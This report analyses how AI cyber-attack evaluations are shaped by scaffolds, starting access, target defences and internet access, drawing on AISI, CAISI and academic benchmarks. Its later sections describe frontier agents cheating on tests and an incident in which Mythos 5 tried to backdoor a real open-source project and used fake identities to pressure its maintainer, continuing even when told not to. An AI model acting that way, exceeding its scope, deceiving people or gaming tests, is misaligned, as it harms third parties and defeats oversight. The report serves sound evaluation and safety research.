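Researchers were already finding large interface effects in 2024, with models that are now obsolete. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, questioned the low scores on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In that test, the model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would exploit or crash the program, without first reasoning or testing anything. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to check its answer.

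The headline results were a rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on one set of tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. But these figures combine the new interface with repeated attempts. The scores for GPT-4 Turbo separate the two:

| Tasks | Original format, 1 attempt | Original format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
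| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

On the first set, Naptime made a large difference even with one attempt. On the second set, it added only 0.04 with one attempt, and most of the improvement appeared when the model could try again. The original-format scores in the second row also reflect a better crash detector, which alone had doubled the model's single-attempt score from 0.16. Some of these tasks had an easy unintended solution, and removing it lowered the final score from 0.76 to 0.55.

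Weaker models gained much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.01 to 0.04 on the first set with one attempt, and Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of skill before it can use a more complex environment. Small details of the prompt also affected scores. One sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash that it needed to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

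Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, compared four scaffolds on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, counting the best of three attempts:

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands with written reflection and planning | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Shell commands only | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Interactive terminal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Shell commands, reflection and web search | 20.0% | 15.0% |

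With the interactive terminal, Claude solved one more task and GPT-4o solved three fewer, with each task worth 2.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the terminal gave the models more options but was also harder to operate. The experiment is weak evidence about these particular scaffolds, but it illustrates that no scaffold is certain to be best for every model.

### Does the gap close as models improve?

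If an interface helps mainly by doing things the model can't do, its effect should shrink as models improve. Several results fit this prediction.

Deng and colleagues ran five existing attack systems on the 104 web tasks. The systems solved 27–39% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5. The difference between the best and worst system fell from 12 percentage points to 9, or from 44% of the lowest score to about 23%. Deng and colleagues argue that much of the older software made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as short context windows and poor knowledge of security tools.

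Their later results support this more strongly. With GPT-5.2, four of the existing systems solved 50–61% of the tasks, while the same model with a plain shell solved 54%. By then, most of the specialised software in those systems added little or nothing.

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tried the same 104 tasks with ordinary coding assistants, which have no software designed for attacks. They ran GPT-5 in three of these assistants, made two passes through the tasks with each, and limited spending to $0.75 per task:

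| Assistant | Solved in first pass | Solved in second pass | Solved in either pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 |

Codex solved 67% of the tasks in a single pass, above the 40–49% that Deng and colleagues reported for specialised systems using the same model. The two teams' set-ups differed in other ways, so the size of this gap isn't reliable. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt didn't improve its score, but switching to GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 improved it substantially.

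Codex's lead in the first pass is unlikely to be chance, but the differences among the three assistants may not be purely a scaffold effect, because a Codex pass also cost more than twice as much. Two OpenCode passes cost $23.86 and together solved 67 tasks, while one Codex pass cost $27.71 and solved 70. The gap at similar cost is therefore much smaller than the single-pass scores suggest.

The most direct test of whether the gap is closing uses Incalmo's networks. According to Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the personal data in the Equifax simulation in 2 of 5 trials, using only a shell and standard Kali Linux tools. It immediately recognised the known flaw and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up.

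Older models did much worse with the same kind of interface. Sonnet 4 copied only one file from this network, and Sonnet 3.5, released a little over a year before Sonnet 4.5, failed in all five trials. A published transcript shows Sonnet 3.5 using most of its first ten commands to investigate a program on its own attack machine. The program was probably part of the researchers' equipment, and none of the ten commands interacted with the target.

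Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 made no progress on 5 of the 9 networks tested, so the interface could still determine its result on those networks.

Models have improved considerably since then. Deng and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant", which is no longer true. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. The two OpenAI models that later solved Zero Energy built some of their own tools.

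*Cochise* (2026), which presents a simple scaffold for penetration testing, similarly concludes from earlier research that strong models can do well with a minimal scaffold, while layers of abstraction help smaller models attack networks with several hosts.

### What the scaffold still changes

Other results show that the scaffold can make a large difference even with strong models. The full version of PentestGPT v2 solved 85% of the web tasks with GPT-5.2, 31 percentage points more than GPT-5.2 solved with a plain shell. With Claude Opus 4.5 it solved 91%, while the best of the older systems solved 60%. The older software may have stopped helping because it addressed problems that newer models could handle without it. Those models still had difficulty choosing between routes and remembering credentials over a long attack.

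Riegler and colleagues also point to AgentFlow, a system by Liu and colleagues that automatically searches for better scaffolds. On a general benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, publicly ranked scaffolds using the same model scored between 20% and 80%. However, these aren't cyberattack tasks, and a ranking open to the public will include some poor scaffolds. In a separate test with an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser, all of which the browser's developer confirmed. That search ran on 192 graphics processors for a week, so the computing power probably contributed to the result as well as the scaffold.

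The experiment by Riegler and colleagues is more controlled and much more extreme. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities and had a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, search for them. In the full system, the model worked alongside software that looked for suspicious code patterns, a collection of handmade test inputs, and a memory-error detector. This system found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on a laptop.

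They then removed the pattern search, the handmade inputs and a step that corrected the labels on the findings. The same model pointed to two of the nine vulnerable lines but produced no input that triggered a vulnerability. The full system's score had come almost entirely from conventional software, and the only finding credited to the model duplicated one that another component had already made.

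Riegler and colleagues had improved the system over five versions using these same nine vulnerabilities, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other programs. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the source code. The comparison does show that a system's score can be almost useless for judging the model inside it. But the researchers tested only one small model, so the comparison isn't evidence that a scaffold would help a strong model as much.

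Ordinary programming tests provide some evidence about stronger models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own coding assistant. That 9.5-percentage-point difference is larger than many of the improvements developers report from one model to the next.

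The scaffold can also affect an agent's efficiency more than its score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks in which evaluators removed the agents' Python, shell or text-editing tools. Scores fell only slightly because the agents generally found simple workarounds, such as running shell commands through Python. One of the two models had more trouble without the shell. The agents made more errors and used more tokens when the Python and shell tools were missing.

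*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar effect on token use in 642 programming tasks. It compared a scaffold that offers only a shell with two that add structured tools for reading, searching and editing files. The open-weight model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with the shell alone and 1.3 million with one of the structured scaffolds. For another model, GLM-5.3, the number was about the same across all three scaffolds.

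In a test with a token limit, a token saving like Kimi K3's has roughly the same effect as doubling the limit. If success rates are still rising at the limit, as in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, a more efficient interface could therefore raise the score even if it gave the model no new capabilities.

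## How do the starting position and the target's defences change the result?

An agent's interface determines what it can do from its own machine, while its starting access, A, and the target's defences, D, determine how much it has to do from there. In AISI's Zero Energy range, one misconfigured router changed A enough to make the first stage of the attack unnecessary.

### The Zero Energy network

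*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

The simulated company runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. Help Net Security describes three forests, which are groups of accounts and machines, each with its own administrators. One is for ordinary corporate work, one for managing the network, and one for research and development. Control of one forest does not normally give control of the others, so an attacker who takes over the corporate forest still has to find a way into the research one.

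The agent had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account in the research forest, and AISI gave no hints about how to get there. AISI designed the range for the agent to start on its Kali Linux machine, take over one of the company's external hosts (machines that accept connections from outside), and then work inwards.

The defences followed many recommended practices. Besides the protective software and the separate workstation for administrators, the network had a central login service for many programs, which leaves fewer passwords to steal. Machines signed or encrypted the traffic between them, so an intruder could not easily alter it.

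Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for agents to find, but Zero Energy had none. This affects how to read a failure. When every model fails on a range with a planted path, the models or their budgets were inadequate. When every model fails on a range without one, there may be no way in at all. The successes of the two Astra models settled that question for Zero Energy:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
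|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A route to the goal therefore existed, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find or follow it. Another GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault that Mathur describes as unrelated to the test. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, before its release and with its safeguards off, and published the results on 1 December.

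For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100%. For 11 in 11, it is about 72% to 100%. The results are too close to show which Astra model is more reliable, although the newer one was much faster and cheaper.

AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the hardened services, design experiments to test them, and combine what they learned on different systems, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This may be partly because there was no planted path. An agent can often follow a planted path by recognising weaknesses it already knows, so it has more reason to do original research when there isn't one.

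### How the router changed the starting position

A company's network normally trusts connections from inside more than connections from outside, and routers help enforce the difference. The router in Zero Energy had a fault that let the agent's machine pass off its connections as internal. The agent could then reach protected services directly, including the domain controllers (the servers that check logins), without first having to break into an external host.

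AISI calls the resulting position "assumed compromise". The term fits only loosely, because penetration testers who start from assumed compromise often have an ordinary employee's account, whereas these agents had no credentials. Their position was closer to that of a visitor who has plugged a laptop into a network socket in the office.

The 23 successes provide little evidence about whether either model could have broken in through the external hosts. Those hosts were a part of the network that AISI had set out to secure, but the fault let the agents go around them. It could still be argued that the agents earned their position, since they had to notice and exploit the fault without being told about it, and real companies misconfigure routers too.

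### Getting in and finishing the attack

An attacker who starts outside a network has to get in before doing anything else there. Every successful attack from outside is therefore one in which the attacker both gained access and then reached the goal. By the definition of conditional probability:

P(whole attack) = P(gaining access) × P(reaching the goal given access)

A test that starts outside the target estimates the probability that the whole attack succeeds, while a test that starts inside estimates only the probability of reaching the goal once the attacker has access. The whole attack could be much less likely to succeed than the second test suggests.

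The Zero Energy results put GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of finishing from inside at 74% or more. If the model could get into such a company 90% of the time, it would complete the whole attack between 67% and 90% of the time. If it could get in only 5% of the time, it would complete the attack between about 4% and 5% of the time. The Zero Energy runs are equally compatible with both cases.

A failure from inside is more informative. A model can't be more likely to complete the whole attack than to complete its second part, so one that fails when it starts inside should also fail when it starts outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same faulty router and still never reached the goal, so AISI's mistake slightly strengthens the evidence that this model could not have completed the full attack. It also weakens the evidence that the Astra models could have done so.

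The success rate from an inside start also only approximates the second term in the formula. An agent that has broken in on its own has already used some of its budget and may have set off an alarm. It also starts from whichever machine it captured, which could be a web server with few connections to the rest of the company. An evaluator who places the agent inside chooses the machine and gives the agent a full budget.

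Averaging each stage of an attack across different companies introduces another error. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful. An agent gets into 80% of the careless companies and, once inside, finishes the attack 90% of the time, so it succeeds at 72% of them. At careful companies the rates are 5% and 30%, so it succeeds at 1.5%. Its overall success rate is about 37%. An evaluator who measured the two stages separately would find averages of 42.5% for getting in and 60% for finishing from inside, and multiply them to get about 26%. This estimate is too low because the agent is more likely to finish the attack at the companies that are easier to get into.

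A small chance of getting in also doesn't protect companies as a group. An agent with a 5% chance of entering any one company and a 90% chance of finishing the attack once inside would succeed 4.5% of the time. If it attacked 20 similar companies and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.955^20, or about 60%. Twenty runs at $168 each would cost under $3,400.

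AISI plans to compare the two starting positions and to use stronger network isolation. The comparison would help to fill this gap. If everything else stayed the same, the two success rates could be used to estimate the missing term. For example, if a model finished 12 of 12 runs from inside and 6 of 12 from outside, its chance of getting in would be roughly 50%. This estimate would be imprecise, because 6 of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%. It would also help to record whether each outside run gained access, because this would show whether the failed runs stopped before or after getting in.

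### Starting inside on purpose

Starting the agent inside the system is the right choice when the evaluator wants to know what someone who already has access could do. In July 2026, AISI published a test of whether an ordinary user of a platform that many people shared could reach other people's work. The agent began with a shell on a developer's virtual machine. Every user had a shell, so measuring how the agent might have obtained one would have added nothing.

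One frontier model found a way to reach other users' workloads and data without any action by the victims. The attack exploited a misconfiguration and linked five independent steps. AISI's engineers could understand the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review was unlikely to find it. Finding the attack took less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project took less than £1,000.

This result also needs no adjustment for realism, unlike Zero Energy's, because the platform was a working system with its own mistakes and the starting access was the same as its users'. However, the result applies only to that platform, and a different one might have no such route.

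### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's earlier ranges deliberately started the agent inside the target network. AISI explained in July 2026 that they also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that an agent faced no penalty for triggering an alert. The Last Ones is a 32-step corporate network that AISI calls small and weakly defended. Cooling Tower has seven steps and ends in an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

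Scores on both ranges rose so quickly that they mean little without a date:

| Date | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (release) | GPT-4o | Average of 1.7 steps | – |
| February 2026 (release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 9.8 steps | See below |
| April 2026 (test) | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 runs | Not finished |
| April 2026 (test) | GPT-5.5 | Finished 2 of 10 runs | – |
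| By July 2026 (test) | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | Finished 6 of 10 runs | Finished 3 of 10 runs |

The first two rows come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI comparison of seven models, and use a budget of 10 million tokens. Raising the budget to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. The later rows count finished runs under larger budgets, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. A later report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, scores GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 on The Last Ones. With ten runs, that is not a meaningful change from 2.

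The best single run in the seven-model comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But a count of steps can exaggerate an agent's progress. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, or 43% of the time. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

Because of the faulty router, all three ranges tested attacks from inside the network, which makes the comparison between The Last Ones and Zero Energy somewhat cleaner than AISI intended. In April 2026, the best model finished a weakly defended network with a planted path in 3 of 10 runs. In November, a newer model succeeded in every run on a hardened network with no planted path. Models improved at what they can do once they have access, but the ranges don't comparably measure how well they get in.

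### A failure at the wrong stage

Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range in April 2026 because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it never reached the industrial equipment and the test gave no evidence of how well it would have done there.

As in the formula for access, the chance of finishing Cooling Tower is the chance of getting through the IT part of the network multiplied by the chance of completing the industrial part from there. If no run gets through the IT part, evaluators have no attempts at the industrial part from which to estimate the second probability. A 0% success rate for the whole range is then compatible with any level of skill at the industrial part.

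Scores for models released up to February 2026 also mostly reflect performance on the early steps of the range. The most recent of these models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

The newer checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 runs are much more informative. Each successful run must have passed both parts, so at least 3 of the 10 got through the IT part. The model's success rate on the industrial part was therefore between 30%, if all ten runs reached it, and 100%, if only three did. To narrow this range, an evaluator could start the agent directly on the industrial network, which would be assumed compromise for a different part of the attack.

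Scoring by steps has the same problem in any range whose steps must be completed in order. Two models with very different skills in the later stages will get the same score if both are stuck on step four. Running each stage from its own starting point is more work for the evaluator, but it makes it possible to measure a model's skill at one stage even if the model failed at another.

### What a range without defenders leaves out

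Zero Energy had many of the defences that prevent intrusions but no team to respond to them, so an agent that takes two days gets the same score as one that takes five hours.

If the target had a response team, an agent's speed would affect the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. An agent that needs h hours then finishes with probability 0.9^h. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest reported run took 5 hours 18 minutes, which gives a 57% chance. Its median of 15.4 hours gives about 20%, and GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours gives about 1%. The two models score almost the same on Zero Energy, but their results could differ greatly against a company with a good security team.

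This calculation assumes that the agents would behave the same way if defenders were watching. An agent that knew about them might make less noise and take longer, or might rush. The agents had no reason to do either on the range, so the recorded runs can't show how stealthy the models would be if they tried.

*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Alias Robotics, reports that the company's automated defender, which closed ports and changed rules during an attack, reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. Alias Robotics was promoting its own approach, and attacking agents have improved quickly, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models. Still, the wide range suggests that the presence of a defender matters less than which network it is defending and how.

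Zero Energy differs from a typical company in other ways, and they don't all push the score in the same direction:

| Feature of Zero Energy | Likely effect on the agent's success |
|---|---|
| No human or AI team responding to intrusions | Raises it |
| A Windows protection for stored credentials turned off | Raises it |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | Raises it, if the agent knows about flaws fixed since then |
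| No employees | Lowers it, because there is nobody to deceive |
| No old or forgotten systems | Lowers it, because these are often the weakest |
| No cloud login services or cloud security tools | Unclear |

The out-of-date software probably had a limited effect. The test took place in November without internet access, so an agent could not look up newly published flaws and would have had to know them already or find them itself.

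The effect of leaving out cloud services is harder to assess. AISI acknowledges that most organisations now rely on them and that fully on-premises networks are unusual. Cloud tools would give defenders more information but also give attackers more accounts and settings to exploit.

These differences explain two statements that seem to conflict. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

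AISI's statement implies that the models can probably do more than the runs showed, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could raise the score on the same network. These are improvements in I or B in the notation s(M; I, A, D, B). Haigh's statement is about the target's defences, D, and a network with a capable security team could lower the same model's score.

Haigh also thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies. He considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves. That is a reasonable inference from the results, but the share depends heavily on how likely a model is to get in, which Zero Energy did not measure.

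### One component or a complete product

An evaluator who tests a single exploit has to make the same choices on a smaller scale. The target can be one software component or a complete product with all its defences running.

A web browser, for example, runs code from every site its user visits, so its developers assume some of it will be hostile. They confine the code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the component that runs the code gains control only inside the sandbox. To take over the computer, the attacker must also escape the sandbox, and may need another flaw in the operating system to gain full administrator rights.

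The probabilities of getting past each layer multiply, as they do in a network. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting past each of three layers, it gets past all three only 12.5% of the time. A benchmark that tests only the innermost component would score this agent at 50%.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra at both scales. According to SecurityWeek, the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. In another test, it broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In a third, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain administrator rights.

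The perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence about real attacks than the browser and operating system results, because the benchmark gives the model a flaw that somebody else has found. The browser and operating system tests required the model to defeat layers of protection in sequence. However, a success in those tests shows only that the attack is possible, and an evaluator would have to repeat the test many times to learn how often it works.

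The perfect score could also reflect memory, because known flaws often have public write-ups that a model may have read in training. OpenAI was concerned about this and built a newer test from 20 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the model's benchmark results, gives a score of 39.0% on the version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

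If the model did memorise some of the older flaws, its starting access included information that the evaluator had not meant to provide. But the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the fall from 100% to 39.0% can't be used to measure how much it memorised. An evaluator could test for a difference in difficulty by running an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If that model also did worse on the newer set, difficulty would explain at least part of the gap.

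In the newer test, GPT-6 Astra was working on recently disclosed flaws when it also discovered two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developer. As in Zero Energy, the agent found routes that the evaluator had not planted. A grader that accepted only the expected flaw would miss such discoveries.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems at odds with OpenAI's browser and operating system results. However, "hardened" has no standard meaning in these tests, so two evaluators can use it for products with different protections turned on.

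The ambiguity of "hardened" matters because OpenAI's safety policy relies on the term. A model reaches the policy's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. Exploit tests mainly provide evidence about the first condition, and cyber ranges about the second.

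AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The results are strong evidence for most of the second condition, since the agents received only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it. They are weaker evidence for "from beginning to end", because the router let the agents skip the beginning.

### How much the agent knows about the flaw

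An exploit test can also start at different points in the search for a flaw. The agent might have to find the flaw itself, or the evaluator might describe it, show where it is or provide the developer's fix. The probability of success divides in the same way as before:

P(working exploit) = P(finding a flaw) × P(exploiting it once found)

When an evaluator describes the flaw to the agent, most of the work of finding it is already done. Two academic benchmarks explicitly vary how much information the agent gets on the same tasks.

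CVE-Bench, which Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues published in 2025, consists of 40 web applications with serious, publicly documented flaws. The agent attacks a running copy of each application and succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or logging in as an administrator. In the zero-day setting it has to find a flaw unaided, while in the one-day setting it receives a short description of the flaw. The names refer to how long the flaw has been public, so the one-day agent represents an attacker who has read a security notice and is looking for companies that haven't yet installed the fix.

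CyberGym, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), is larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, and has four levels of information:

| Level | What the agent receives | Comparable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code | Someone searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw | Someone who has read a security notice |
| 2 | All of that and a record of where the program crashes | Someone with a leaked bug report |
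| 3 | All of that and the corrected code | Someone studying a newly released fix |

In CyberGym, the agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version of a program but not in the corrected one. This is an early stage of an attack, and making a program crash is usually much easier than taking control of it. High scores on CyberGym and CVE-Bench therefore reflect different abilities, even when the agent starts with a description of the flaw in both.

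The two benchmarks also differ in whether the agent can read the program. CyberGym supplies source code at every level, while an agent in CVE-Bench studies the application from outside by sending it requests. Source code can matter as much as a description. In David and Gervais's experiments, it roughly doubled the share of runs in which agents found and confirmed a planted flaw. Attackers can get the source code of open-source software but usually not that of a company's private applications, so whether supplying it is realistic depends on the target.

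Comparing an agent's scores at different levels shows which part of the task is difficult for it. An agent that does badly at level 0 and well at level 1 can trigger flaws but has trouble finding them. An agent that does badly even at level 3, where the corrected code shows almost exactly where the flaw was, has a more basic problem.

The target's defences determine which level matters most. An attacker can study a fix only after its release, and the resulting exploit works only on machines that haven't installed it. This is one reason the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A company that does so has little to fear from an agent that succeeds only at level 3, but installing fixes quickly gives it no protection against an agent that succeeds at level 0.

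## What does open internet access add to a test, and what does it cost?

An evaluator can't control how much an agent knows about a flaw if the agent can look it up. With a web connection, an agent in CVE-Bench's zero-day setting might find the security notice, which would turn the test into the one-day version. Public internet access therefore changes the starting access, A, as well as the interface, I. The agent can read anything published about the target, download programs, and contact people and services outside the test.

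### Why evaluators allow it

Real attackers use the internet. AISI used to allow open internet access in its cyber ranges because its agents needed to download tools and it wanted conditions close to those of a capable human attacker. An isolated agent may fail because it lacks a program that any attacker could download in a minute, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate the model.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, reports that agents in CAISI's own tests used internet access mostly to install software packages. On security tasks, they also read documentation and "cheat sheets" for programs and languages, and used FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI accepts that full access is sometimes necessary, or the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities.

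There is little evidence on how much an agent loses without open internet access. In the 2024 Cybench comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task with web search than without it, and GPT-4o solved one fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run with the internet off, so a strong model on a well-equipped machine can sometimes succeed offline, although it can't look up newly published flaws as a real attacker could.

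Open internet access also has three drawbacks. The agent may find the answer online instead of solving the task, it may act on real systems, and the score may no longer measure the skill the evaluator intended to test.

### Finding the answer online

CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that it would not have in the situation the test imitates. Competitors often publish their solutions to capture-the-flag tasks after a competition ends. CAISI searched its old records for agents that had found these solutions:

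| Test | What the agent found | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security puzzles | A published walkthrough or flag | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1, nine other models: 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 programming tasks | A newer version of the code, with the problem already fixed | o3: 2, four other models: 0 |

Successful lookups were therefore rare, at least among models from 2025. These figures are counts, not rates, because CAISI ran some models on Cybench more often than others. Its search may also have missed cases. CAISI's instructions for Cybench hadn't told the models not to look up flags.

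More recent models try to cheat fairly often. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor checked cyber test runs for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. These rates cover every kind of attempt, including attacks on machines that weren't the target, so only some of the attempts involved searching for a solution. AISI staff read the transcripts to check for cheating, and as far as AISI knows, none of these attempts has inflated its published scores. Staff couldn't rely on asking the models instead, because the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

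Even if models found published answers to only a modest share of tasks, comparisons between them would be distorted. Suppose one model can solve 30% of a set of tasks by itself and another can solve 70%, and each finds a published answer for a fifth of the tasks it can't solve. The first model scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44%, and the second scores 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76%. The measured gap is 32 percentage points instead of 40 because the weaker model gained more from looking up answers.

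Whether a lookup counts as cheating depends on the threat model. Nobody has published the password of a real company's server, so an agent that downloads a flag has done something no attacker could do. But attackers search for published exploits, and an evaluator measuring how well an agent can use known flaws might reasonably allow the agent to do the same. CAISI's revised rules for CVE-Bench allow agents to download the target's source code, as human researchers would, but not to look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw.

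An agent without internet access can sometimes still find the answer instead of solving the task. CAISI found that some agents had read a Cybench flag from a configuration file accidentally left where they could read it.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

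In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found an open-source project whose name matched a keyword from the range. The project had nothing to do with AISI. The agent submitted malicious code to it and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A member of the public warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

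*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt. Its plan depended on a machine inside the range installing the altered software, but no machine there would have done so. The open connection therefore gave the agent a way to harm people outside the test without helping it solve the task.

The Hacker News also warns against reading the counts of 17 and 2 as rates. Most of the actions belonged to a few connected chains, and AISI hasn't established that the two models faced the same conditions. Counting runs is somewhat better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). Even these runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages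 and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI says the agents were trying to complete their task, and names several things that contributed:

- AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.
- It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are among the models' safeguards.
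- In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task without going out of scope.
- Nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic afterwards, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.
- The instructions did not forbid the agents to use the open internet against others or to deceive people.

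Agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. No agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI had built a barrier around its own systems but left agents able to reach the public internet. Willison (2026), a software developer, was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing at all, and thought it unsurprising that open access combined with disabled classifiers led to attacks on real targets.

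AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened network controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its evaluations.

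### Replaying the attack

The incident did not show whether clearer information or a plain prohibition would have stopped Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published in October, examined why the model had pursued the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full technical account.

The researchers took the model's summary of its earlier work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added facts to the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection generated the responses to the model's actions. In separate trials, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

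Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every observed sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also inserted a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

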